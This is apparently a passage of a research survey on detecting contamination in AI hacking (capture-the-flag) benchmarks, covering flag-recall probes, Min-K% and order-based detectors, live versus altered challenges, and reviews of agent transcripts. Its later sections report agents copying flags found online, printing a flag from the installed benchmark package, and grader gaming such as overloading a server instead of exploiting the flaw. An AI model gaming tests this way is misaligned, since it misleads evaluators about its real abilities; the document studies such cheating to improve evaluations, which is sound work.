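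| | picoCTF, exact | picoCTF, partial | NYU, exact | NYU, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 27 | 7 of 27 | 0 of 61 | at most 2 of 61 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 27 | 7 of 27 | 0 of 61 | at most 2 of 61 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 61 | at most 2 of 61 |

The partial matches are weak evidence, because a four-character match could be just the word "days", which anyone might put in a guess about the baker. The two exact flags are better evidence, depending on how guessable they were. But in the same study an agent running Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF puzzles when it had the files, so flags that the model can recite on request account for few of its solutions.

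The NYU result is harder to interpret because every flag in NYU CTF Bench has been in a public database since 2024, yet no model recited one. Developers may have kept the database out of the training data, or the models may have trained on it too few times to recite it, and the probe can't distinguish between these. It also can't detect whether a model trained on write-ups that explain the trick but omit the flag. A model may also refuse to answer because the request looks like cheating or hacking, so testers should record refusals separately from wrong answers.

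*CTFusion* tested this less directly, by telling agents not to use anything they had learned about the specific challenge and to rely on their own reasoning. On 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 49 out of a possible 360 without the instruction and 35 with it. The paper attributes much of the difference to remembered solutions. But a model may not be able to set aside what it has learned, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using general knowledge that was allowed. The gap is also small enough that, if the runs were independent, one at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

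### Using the model's probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A tester who can see these probabilities can feed in an existing text and measure how well the model predicts it. Membership inference uses such measurements to decide whether a text was in the training data.

A well-known method is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The method ignores the easy words and averages over the hardest:

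Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the text, xᵢ is its i-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token after reading the ones before it. The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best.

For a text of ten tokens, for example, the method uses the two least likely tokens. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is the average of their natural logarithms, −4.6 and −3.9, which is about −4.3. If it gave them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4. The tester picks a threshold between the scores of seen and unseen text and treats any text that scores above it as seen.

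On a test set called WikiMIA, the method had an average AUC of 0.72, meaning that a randomly chosen seen text would score higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models, so the method is likely to work less well on challenge descriptions, which are often only a few sentences.

Even the 0.72 is probably too high. Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017, which they treated as seen, and 394 on events from 2023 or later, which they treated as unseen. New names and events are harder for a model to predict even if it never trained on the older articles, so a detector can score well just by telling old text from new. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a fairer test by Duan and colleagues, who compared texts that the Pythia models had trained on with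 texts held back from the same collection. Detectors did barely better than chance. The age difference would distort results more in a comparison of 2018 write-ups with 2026 ones, because hacking tools and jargon change quickly.

Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026) reports results for a new detector on it, though the paper also uses the test set that Duan and colleagues built.

The method also tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). It needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide, and a refined version, Min-K%++, needs them for the model's whole vocabulary. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to identify some of the training data of models like GPT-4 without token probabilities.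 But it is much harder to show that a particular text was never in the training data.

The sources also disagree about paraphrased text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says that methods like Min-K% get worse at detecting reworded text, but in the tests by Shi and colleagues, rewording lowered the AUC by at most 0.02. The dates may also explain why the drop was so small, because an article about a 2023 event is still about a 2023 event after rewording.

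### Does the model prefer the published order?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that uses the order of a benchmark's questions instead of comparing old texts with new ones. A benchmark usually comes as a file with its questions in some order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. A model that trained on the file may do so, because it learned which question follows which.

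The tester joins the questions together in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives the text. They then shuffle the questions m times and do the same for each shuffle. If b of the shuffles score higher than the published order, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1/100. For a model that wasn't trained on the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to score highest, so the published one would do so by chance one time in 100. With m shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), however far the published order outscores the shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a version that splits the file into sections, compares the published order with the average shuffle in each, and combines the results with a standard statistical test.

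They tried both versions on a small model they had trained themselves, adding each of ten test sets to its training data between one and 100 times. Both versions detected all seven sets added ten or more times and missed all three added once. In a follow-up, reliable detection required about four copies. They then tested public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to several open models and multilingual benchmarks, and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma.

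The test gives false alarms when a benchmark's published order isn't arbitrary, which is often the case for hacking benchmarks. *CTFusion* prints logs in which NYU CTF Bench's puzzles from the 2018 qualifying round are grouped by category, starting with cryptography and then forensics. A model might give that order a higher probability just because it's tidy. An author could prevent this by shuffling the list before publishing it.

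The test's main weakness for this purpose is that it detects only a copy of the benchmark file, and that would be harder to fix. A model could have trained on a separate blog post about each challenge in Cybench and still assign no higher probability to Cybench's order than to any other.

### Which methods have testers tried on hacking puzzles?

Most research on detection uses encyclopedia articles, exam questions and programming exercises. Of these detection methods, only flag recall has published results on several hacking benchmarks.

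| Method | What the tester needs | Tried on security challenges? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the training data | The training data | Apparently not by outsiders; AICrypto checked its multiple-choice questions against the web |
| Canary strings | A chat window, and a string that the author put there in advance | At least one benchmark includes them |
| Completing the description | A chat window | Apparently not |
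| Flag recall | A chat window | Yes: Turtayev and colleagues, Benkraouda and colleagues |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Apparently not |
| Published order | Token probabilities, and a benchmark in arbitrary order | Apparently not |

Developers may well have run some of the others privately. They could run all six, because they have the training data and the token probabilities.

### How often are the detectors right?

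Some newer methods combine weak evidence from many texts, which is easier than judging one text at a time. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models, in cases where the right answer was known. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

One part of the study shows how differently they fail. The researchers took four sections of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and asked whether four sizes of Pythia had trained on the training half and the held-out half of each. That made 32 cases for each method:

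- **LLM Dataset Inference** got 28 right. It compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model certainly hasn't seen, and testers often don't have any.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** uses a second model to write the comparison texts. It got 12 right, because a couple of thousand examples were too few to train a good imitator.
- **CoDeC** checks whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset makes its predictions worse, which suggests that it already knows the dataset. It got 16 right, by answering "trained on" all 32 times.

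The first method did well in conditions close to its best case. It used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison, far more than InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench or Cybench contains. On other datasets, where the comparison texts differed in style or subject from the suspect ones, it produced false positives.

Later training can also hide the evidence that a model has seen a benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on benchmark questions with worked answers, then tried ten detectors. At first several worked fairly well, with AUCs of around 0.73, but detection got worse after a short period of reinforcement learning on other problems. The models still kept an advantage from the benchmark training, with one scoring 5 percentage points higher on average than a version that had the same two stages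 of training without the benchmark. When the researchers instead took models that could already reason well and trained them on the benchmark as a final step, almost every detector performed close to chance.

This matters for hacking tests because the strongest agents run on reasoning models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The experiments used fairly small models and deliberate contamination, so the effect may differ in a frontier model whose training data accidentally included a few write-ups. Accidental exposure seems unlikely to be easier to detect.

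Another common sign of contamination is that a model does worse on questions from after its training cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that this sign depends on how the questions are written. They used a language model to turn maths and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems, then tested eight models on them. Average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after the cutoff. But when they blanked out words in the abstracts of papers from an earlier benchmark and asked models to fill them in, three models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse on abstracts from after the cutoff.

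The most natural explanation is that the models had trained on the older papers, which helped them fill in the exact wording but not solve new problems based on them. If so, the lack of a drop on the rewritten problems is not evidence that the papers were absent from the training data. The rewritten problems may still be a good test, since remembering the paper didn't seem to help.

### What is a negative result worth?

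Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that a detector can find nothing either because the benchmark is clean or because the test was too weak. How weak depends on three things: the number of items, the fraction of them that the model saw, and how differently the model treats seen and unseen items. They give a rough formula for the smallest fraction that a tester can expect to detect:

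smallest detectable fraction ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the difference between the average detector scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant 2.486 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting contamination when it exists.

Suppose a detector has e = 0.5, which is better than chance but not good. On a benchmark the size of NYU CTF Bench, with 200 challenges, a tester could expect to notice only if the model had seen at least about 35% of them. The threshold is 50% for InterCode-CTF's 100 challenges and 79% for Cybench's 40, so this detector could find nothing on Cybench even if the model had seen half the challenges. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small tests, so these figures are only a guide.

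They also added benchmark questions to a small model's training data in different forms. Exact copies left the strongest signal and paraphrases a weaker one. When they added only the answers, the apparent signal was drift that also occurred in models trained without them. This suggests that a detector could miss a model trained on a list of flags without the hacking puzzles themselves.

Negative results from flag recall are weak for a similar reason. The probe caught 2 of the 27 picoCTF puzzles in the *Reveree* test, or about 7%, assuming that all 27 were in Opus 4.7's training data, which is reasonable because they are old and widely discussed. At that rate, if the model had seen half of 100 other puzzles, the probe would catch three or four. The model would still have seen about 46 of the remaining 96 or so, so a negative result would lower the chance of exposure for any one puzzle only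 from 50% to 48%.

Testers can make a negative result more informative by running the same probe on famous puzzles that the model has almost certainly seen and on private ones that it can't have seen, and reporting those results too. If the probe recovers most of the famous flags and none of the private ones, its failure to recover flags from a third set is some evidence that the model hasn't seen those challenges. If it recovers hardly any of the famous flags, the tester has learned little, and the entry on the form from Angulo and colleagues should stay "unknown".

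Even a positive result doesn't show how much exposure raised a score, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), detectors based on output statistics describe a whole benchmark and can't be used to judge any single solution. Opus 4.7 could recite two picoCTF flags, but an agent running it may still have solved those two challenges using their files.

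## Do scores fall when challenges are newer or rewritten?

Testers can also look for signs of memorization in the scores. If a model has learned solutions from old write-ups, it should do worse on challenges that appeared after its training cutoff, and on old challenges changed so that the published solution no longer works. Both comparisons work on closed models, because the tester needs only scores.

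Scores may fall on newer or rewritten challenges simply because those challenges are harder. To compare old challenges with new ones, a tester needs two sets that would be equally hard for someone who had seen neither, and has to give the agents the same harness, budget and number of attempts on both. To compare a challenge with an altered version, the tester needs a change that wouldn't slow down someone who had never seen the original. The tester also has to know how much scores vary when the same agent repeats the same challenges. None of the studies of hacking agents described below meets all these conditions.

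### Old challenges and live ones

For *CTFusion*, published in May 2026, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025, before anyone had published solutions. They picked them from 192 events listed on CTFtime, looking for varied challenges and software that let a program fetch challenges and submit flags. The agents shared one team account, so they took up a single place on the public scoreboard. The researchers' software kept a separate record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

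There were six agents, made by combining three models with two harnesses. EnIGMA gives one model a set of hacking tools, while D-CIPHER has one copy of the model plan and others carry out the steps. Each agent had three attempts per challenge, at up to about $3 an attempt. The researchers ran the same agents, with the same limits, on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The paper gives its results as percentages, which work out to these counts:

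| Model | Harness | NYU CTF Bench (180 challenges) | Live competitions (176 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) |
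| Average | | 26 (14.4%) | 11 (6.3%) |

These models were already old by late 2026, so their scores don't show what agents can do now. Every agent did about twice as well on the old challenges as on the new ones, and a gap as large as the average one would occur by chance only about one time in 90. So the old challenges were easier for these agents, either because the models had seen solutions or because the challenges were easier for anyone.

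The training cutoffs don't help separate these explanations. All the NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, before the cutoff of every model in the test, and all the live ones came after. Every model could therefore have trained on any of the old challenges but none of the live ones, which leaves no model to serve as a comparison.

*CTFusion* compared the difficulty of the live and old events using CTFtime's event weights. CTFtime uses these weights to rank teams, and bases them on participation, past results and a community vote. The live events averaged 39.64 and the old ones 31.64. *CTFusion* describes the two groups as broadly comparable, but notes that the live events were somewhat harder by this measure.

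Other results in the same paper show that the weights are a poor measure of difficulty, though. NYU's competition has a qualifying round and a final, and the average weight is almost the same for both (31.8 and 31.4). But the agents succeeded in 6.5% of their attempts at qualifying challenges and 3.4% of their attempts at finals challenges. (Finals have fewer players and so perhaps fewer write-ups, which could explain part of the difference.) If the live challenges were harder than the old ones by a similar amount, difficulty alone would nearly account for the main result.

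There are reasons to think the challenges at the live events were harder than NYU's, which come from a competition for university students. One of the live events was the 2025 SekaiCTF, and an earlier SekaiCTF supplied 12 of Cybench's professional-level puzzles. More than half of the 2,239 teams at the 2025 event solved nothing, and five of the six agents didn't place.

The three models' scores fell by similar factors, between 2.2 and 2.4. This would be expected if the live challenges were simply harder, or if all three models had trained on much the same write-ups. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination, and call their results "indicative rather than definitive".

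### Two more experiments on the old challenges

The researchers also tried to suppress memory directly by instructing agents to rely on their own reasoning, as described earlier. Total solves fell from 49 to 35, with a larger drop for GPT-4.1 (26 to 17) than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (23 to 18).

The one-in-ten chance given earlier for a gap of this size comes from a test that treats the two sets of 360 results as unrelated, although they came from the same challenges. A paired test, which counts only the challenges where the result changed, could be much more sensitive. If 16 solves disappeared and 2 new ones appeared, a change that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 760. If 28 disappeared and 14 appeared, it would be about one time in 20. The paper reports only totals, which are the same in both cases, so a paired test can't be done from the published results.

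The instruction, which begins "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge", may also have held back general skills, and better statistics wouldn't settle whether it did. The researchers could have checked by giving the same instruction on the live challenges, which had no published solutions to remember. If agents had solved fewer of those challenges with the instruction than without it, that would have shown that the instruction was suppressing something other than remembered solutions.

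In another experiment, D-CIPHER had a web search tool. Its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent looked up the answer. It copied a flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

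The 71 lookups are enough to explain all 62 extra solves. Lookups were likely because the prompt told the agent to start with a web search and gave an example plan that included searching for "techniques and solutions". The experiment shows that solutions to many of these challenges are easy to find online, which makes it more plausible that the models trained on some of them. It can't show what the models had learned in training, because it only covers answers an agent finds during a test.

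### A fairer comparison

A better test would use models with cutoffs on both sides of a challenge's publication. Suppose Model A has a cutoff at the end of 2024 and Model B at the end of 2025, and a tester gives both of them challenges from three years. The numbers here are made up:

| Challenges from | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (before both cutoffs) | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
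| 2025 (between the cutoffs) | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| 2026 (after both cutoffs) | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

Model B's lead is 15 points larger in 2025, and only B could have trained on solutions from that year, so the extra 15 points are a reasonable estimate of how much exposure to those solutions helped. B's overall advantage doesn't explain the larger lead, and neither does the fact that the 2026 challenges are harder than the 2024 ones. The estimate would be wrong if B had also improved at some skill that came up often in 2025. It also becomes unreliable when scores are near 0% or 100%, because a lead has little room to grow.

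*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* applied this idea to LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming problems with known publication dates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a statistically significant sign of leakage at its own cutoff (p = 0.023 and p = 0.017), and neither showed one at any other model's cutoff. A general change in difficulty should have affected both models on the same date, so this is good evidence that they had benefited from exposure. People post solutions to both programming problems and hacking challenges after contests, but the result doesn't show how large the effect would be for hacking.

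The tester should also match old and new challenges on difficulty. The share of human teams that solved each challenge is a better measure than a weight for the whole event, and many competitions publish it. But a challenge that 10% of teams solve at a school contest is probably easier than one that 10% solve at SekaiCTF, so the tester should compare events with similar players, or count only teams that entered both. And if human teams now use AI agents, a 2026 challenge may be harder than a 2018 one with the same solve rate.

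Studies of real software flaws have come closer to a balanced comparison. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Given the fix for each flaw but no internet access, an agent had to write a program that triggered the flaw in the unfixed version. Fixes for 58 of the flaws predated the model's cutoff, and fixes for the other 42 came later. Flaws that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations were much harder for the agents, so the researchers checked whether these were equally common in both groups and found that they made up about 24% of each.

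In *Patch-to-PoC*, the stronger of two configurations succeeded on 58.6% of the older flaws and 52.4% of the newer ones. The other succeeded on 48.3% and 45.2%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and *Patch-to-PoC* concludes that success isn't sensitive to the cutoff. But the study could have missed a large effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the stronger configuration runs from a 26-point fall to a 14-point rise. Memory may also help less on this task, because the agent can learn a lot about a flaw from its fix.

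In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a larger collection of 1,507 flaws found in open-source software between 2017 and April 2025. They added 139 recent flaws partly to check for contamination, and found no strong effect. But the best agents succeeded only about 20% of the time, which suggests remembered solutions weren't helping much on most of the older flaws either.

Many benchmarks are too small to show whether scores fall on newer challenges. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three flaws published after the cutoff of any model it tested. Different agents and models attempted these three, giving 16 results in each setting. The paper doesn't report a single before-and-after rate, on the grounds that this would count the same flaws repeatedly and confuse recency with difficulty.

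By a rough calculation, a tester needs about 390 old challenges and 390 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 50% to 40%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges. Comparing originals with altered versions takes fewer, because each challenge serves as its own comparison. If 12% of challenges went from solved to unsolved and 2% went the other way, about 110 would be enough. If the results were noisier, with 20% becoming unsolved and 10% becoming solved, it would take about 230.

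### What does a new flag rule out?

The simplest way to alter a challenge is to replace its flag with a random string. For the baker puzzle from the first section, a tester would run the baker's program on a new message, such as flag{7c1e90b4}, and give the agent the resulting gibberish. The old answer, flag{count_the_days}, would be wrong.

A new flag defeats an agent that can only reproduce the old one, whether it learned the old flag in training or found it during the test. In the web search experiment in *CTFusion*, new flags would have made all 63 copied answers wrong. But an agent that couldn't copy a flag might have followed the steps in the write-up instead. For example, a write-up that says to try all 31 days works just as well on the new message.

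A new flag rarely makes a challenge harder, as long as the tester keeps the flag's recognisable parts. For example, someone who undoes all 31 possible shifts can recognise the right result by its opening "flag{", even if the rest is random. In some cryptography puzzles, the solution also depends on the flag's length or its use of ordinary words, so the tester has to preserve those too. The tester also needs the author's original code to rebuild the files, and that code may be lost for old competitions.

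Changing a challenge's flag can also directly reveal that an agent memorized the old one. If the agent submits the old flag, and that flag was long or random enough to be hard to guess, the agent must have got it from somewhere other than the challenge files.

Other changes make it harder to recognise the challenge or to reuse the published method:

| Change | What it defeats | What still works | Does it make the challenge harder? |
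|---|---|---|---|
| New random flag | A remembered or copied flag | A remembered method | Rarely |
| New title and description | Recognising the challenge by its name, or searching for it | Recognising it from the code | Only if the new text omits a hint |
| New names in the code | Recognising the code by its names | Recognising its structure | Usually a little |
| New keys or numbers | Remembered results from partway through a solution | A script that works for any numbers | Only if the new numbers take more work |
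| Irrelevant extra code | Recognising the code by its appearance | The old method, after finding the relevant part | Yes |
| Obfuscation (disguising the whole program) | Most recognition from the code | The old method, after undoing the disguise | Yes, often greatly |
| A different flaw | The old method | General hacking knowledge | It is now a different challenge |

A method that still works after all the smaller changes may be closer to a real skill than to a memorised answer. The most difficult case is distributional contamination, where the pattern is familiar from many similar challenges. Changing the names and numbers in one challenge does not remove that pattern.

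### One challenge in 24 versions

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested many such changes systematically in *Capture the Flags*. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, takes a challenge written in Python and produces 24 versions, including the original. All of them behave the same way, so the same attack works on each, and the tool runs the official solution to confirm this.

The tool can make these changes:

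- **Renaming** replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with programming terms or random text in various languages.
- **Insertion** adds loops that never run, conditions that make no difference, functions that nothing uses, or irrelevant comments.
- **Combined insertion** adds some of all four, but limits each so that the program ends up about as long as it would with one kind.
- **Obfuscation** uses a separate program, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt the text inside the code and compress the result.

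The 24 versions come from combining these. Renaming can come before any kind of insertion, for example, and obfuscation can follow anything.

The team built families from 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They tested nine models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max, MiniMax M2.1 and Magistral Medium. They ran four of these again with a high reasoning setting, for 13 configurations in all. Each configuration tried every version five times, with up to 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions per run. That makes 1,040 runs for each type of change:

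| Version | Runs that found the flag |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Combined insertion | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with combined insertion | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% |
| Redundant conditions, then obfuscated | 22.9% (the lowest of the 24) |

Renaming made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on familiar names in the code. They may still have recognised the challenges, since the tool changes the code but not the description. The drops from the four kinds of insertion used separately add up to 17 percentage points, but combining them lowered scores by 34 points, even though the program was no longer than with one kind. High reasoning settings made little difference overall.

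Most of the fall in scores seems to come from the extra work the agents had to do. They made 8,776 tool calls on the versions with combined insertion, compared with 4,440 on the originals, and used many of the extra calls to search for the relevant lines. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failed runs hit the token limit, and 1.1% ended after the agent submitted three wrong flags.

Honarvar and colleagues describe two runs of DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated challenge. In both, the agent quickly saw that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one run, the script worked and the agent solved the challenge easily. In the other, the script had a typing error, and the agent tried several other approaches before getting it right, then ran out of tokens before finishing. Because the agent had understood what to do, this failure is not evidence that it needed to remember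 a solution to the original challenge.

The obfuscated versions also provide a check on remembered flags. Because every version behaves like the original, the flag stays the same, and an agent that had memorised it could submit it without reading the code at all. Three of the 16 challenges only require running a supplied script, and the agents solved these almost every time, however much the code had changed. These three account for about 19 of the 28.4 percentage points on the obfuscated versions. On the other 13 challenges, the agents found the flag in only about 12% of obfuscated runs, against about 98% of runs on the originals. So flags that the agents could recite from the description probably explain few of the original solves. (An agent might have remembered a flag and still run out of tokens before trying it, but submitting a guess is cheap.)

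These results come from easy challenges. The team chose ones that models could already solve, because making a challenge harder would reveal nothing if models already failed it. Of the 18 Python challenges they found in Cybench, models could reliably solve only two when the challenges were selected. Memory might matter more on the other 16, where a model that couldn't work out the solution might still recall it.

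### When does a fall mean lost recall?

Benkraouda and colleagues tested milder changes in the *Reveree* study, whose flag-recall results appeared in the previous section. They renamed the reverse-engineering challenges that each model had solved and reran the agent, then reworded the descriptions and reran it again. The programs stayed the same, so the new versions should have been about as hard as the originals for a solver who had never seen the challenges.

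On the picoCTF puzzles, success fell by at most 5 points. On the NYU puzzles, renaming lowered success by about 8 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 19 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 30 for GPT-5. Rewording lowered it by 8, 12.5 and 25 points, respectively. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models use both memorisation and real analysis, because they still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before.

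Even the larger falls are weak evidence of memory. Based on the percentages, Opus 4.7 lost about 2 of its 26 solves after renaming, Codex lost 3 of 16 and GPT-5 lost 6 of 20. Each model had one attempt at each version, and the researchers retested only challenges that it had already solved. Some of those first successes must have been lucky, so the models would probably have failed a few on a second run even if nothing had changed. *Patch-to-PoC* repeated its test under identical settings and lost 11 of 56 successes (20%) but gained 7 new ones. Rerunning only the successes would have shown the losses but not the gains. The tasks were different, so 20% is only a rough guide, but only GPT-5's fall exceeds it.

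The difference between the two benchmarks also doesn't fit the explanation that the models had memorised flags. They could recite a few picoCTF flags and no NYU flags, yet the changes had more effect on the NYU puzzles. The agents found those puzzles harder, so they may simply have solved them less consistently. Or the models may have learned methods from NYU write-ups and used the puzzle titles to recall those methods. Running the unaltered puzzles again would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

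Making the same change to challenges that the model can't have seen would help even more. Suppose obfuscation lowers an agent's score from 80% to 50% on old challenges and from 70% to 40% on new, unpublished ones. Both scores fall by 30 points, so the likely cause is added difficulty. If renaming lowers the old score from 80% to 65% but leaves the new one at 70%, lost recall is a much better explanation. None of these studies of hacking agents made this comparison.

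Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on programming problems in *Test of Time*. They took 400 LiveCodeBench problems and had another model rewrite all of them so that the same solutions would still work. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the original problems that dated from after their training cutoffs, but this clear drop disappeared with the rewritten versions. If rewriting had only made the problems harder, it should have lowered scores on both sides of the cutoff and left the drop in place. The simplest explanation is that the models had been recognising older problems by their wording. The rewriting might also have made the older and newer problems more alike in other ways, such as how clearly they were stated.

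Rewording doesn't always remove such a gap. In the same study, GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower on multiple-choice questions about news events from after its cutoff than on questions about earlier events, and the gap was still 5 points after the questions were reworded. That makes sense, because someone who knows what happened can answer however the question is phrased. Similarly, a model that remembers a hacking method could still use it on a reworded challenge.

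*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compared ways of altering multiple-choice questions and found a general trade-off in rewriting tests. Small changes tended to keep the new test faithful to the old one but gave little protection against contamination. Larger changes gave more protection but made the test less faithful.

How an agent fails can help show why its score fell. If it runs out of tokens while making progress, the tester can repeat the run with a larger budget. If the score then recovers, that suggests the new version simply takes more work. If the agent keeps applying the published solution to a version where that solution no longer works, reliance on memory is the more likely cause. Testers can see how an agent failed only by reading the individual traces.

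Angulo and colleagues advise choosing the changes before scoring, which matters most when there are many of them. With 24 versions of every challenge, some will produce lower scores by chance, and a tester who picked the worst one afterwards could make almost any model look as though it had memorised the original.

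## Did the agent work out the answer or find it during the test?

A model can't have trained on a challenge created after its training cutoff, but an agent running that model can still find the answer during the test. Suppose a student club publishes the baker puzzle on a Friday, a player posts a write-up on Sunday, and a tester gives the puzzle to an agent with web access on Monday. Even if the model finished training a year earlier, the agent can read the write-up and copy the flag.

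Finding the answer during the test is called acquired contamination. Keeping a challenge private only partly prevents it, because an agent that can't find the answer on the web may still find the flag if someone left it on the machine.

Testers can more easily tell whether an agent found the answer during the test than what the model trained on, because they have the trace. If the agent searched for the puzzle's title or opened a leftover file, the trace usually shows it. Since late 2025, several groups have searched large numbers of traces for such signs.

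### Finding the answer and fooling the scorer

An agent can also score a point without learning the flag. If the scorer accepts anything that begins with "flag{", an agent that submits flag{anything} gets a 1.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this "grader gaming" and use "solution contamination" for finding the answer. They count both as cheating because the agent exploits a gap between what the test should measure and how the tester built it. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the agent's action changed what the agent knew about the answer or only how the scorer treated its submission. The two problems need different fixes, because cutting off the web won't repair a badly written scorer, and even a scorer that compares strings perfectly will accept a copied flag.

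Grader gaming is a bigger problem in tests where the scorer checks for an effect instead of a string. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a known software flaw to do something specific to a server, such as making it stop responding. Hamin and Edelman report that in 4.8% of the logs from one version of this test, agents succeeded by overloading the server instead of using the flaw.

Evaluators mostly use the word "cheating" without implying bad intent. *Background*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. If nobody told an agent to stay off the web, looking up a write-up of the challenge may be a sensible way to do the task, but the resulting score doesn't measure hacking ability.

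### The CAISI review

In late 2025, CAISI used language models to review the logs of its earlier tests because there were too many to read by hand. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer got the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples. Three reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently succeeded.

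On Cybench, CAISI found four solves that relied on flags or walkthroughs from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. These made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs. CAISI found none by the other models, most of which were older or weaker. It also discovered that agents had found a solution string accidentally included in a configuration file.

The reviewers also found that all 14 models in this part of the review tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 challenges, usually by combining words from the description. Some models did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain Cybench scores, though it may matter more on school-level puzzles with more predictable flags.

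CAISI treats the 0.3% as a lower bound because the reviewers may have missed cases. The figure also comes from a mixture of models, some of which solved few challenges by any means. But CAISI's old instructions didn't tell the agents that looking up Cybench flags was against the rules, so they might have looked up fewer if the instructions had been clearer.

### Why a later audit found so much more

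Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. A language model judged from each run's trace whether the agent had cheated, a program searched the trace for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, agents cheated in 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%). All but one of the models cheated at least once.

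Part of the difference from CAISI's result is real, because most of these models were newer and every agent had a web search tool. But the researchers also defined cheating more broadly. They counted a solve as a "cheated pass" if the agent ran a search that named the competition, even if the search turned up nothing useful and the agent then solved the puzzle unaided. The 37.1% is therefore probably well above the share of solves that depended on an answer the agent found.

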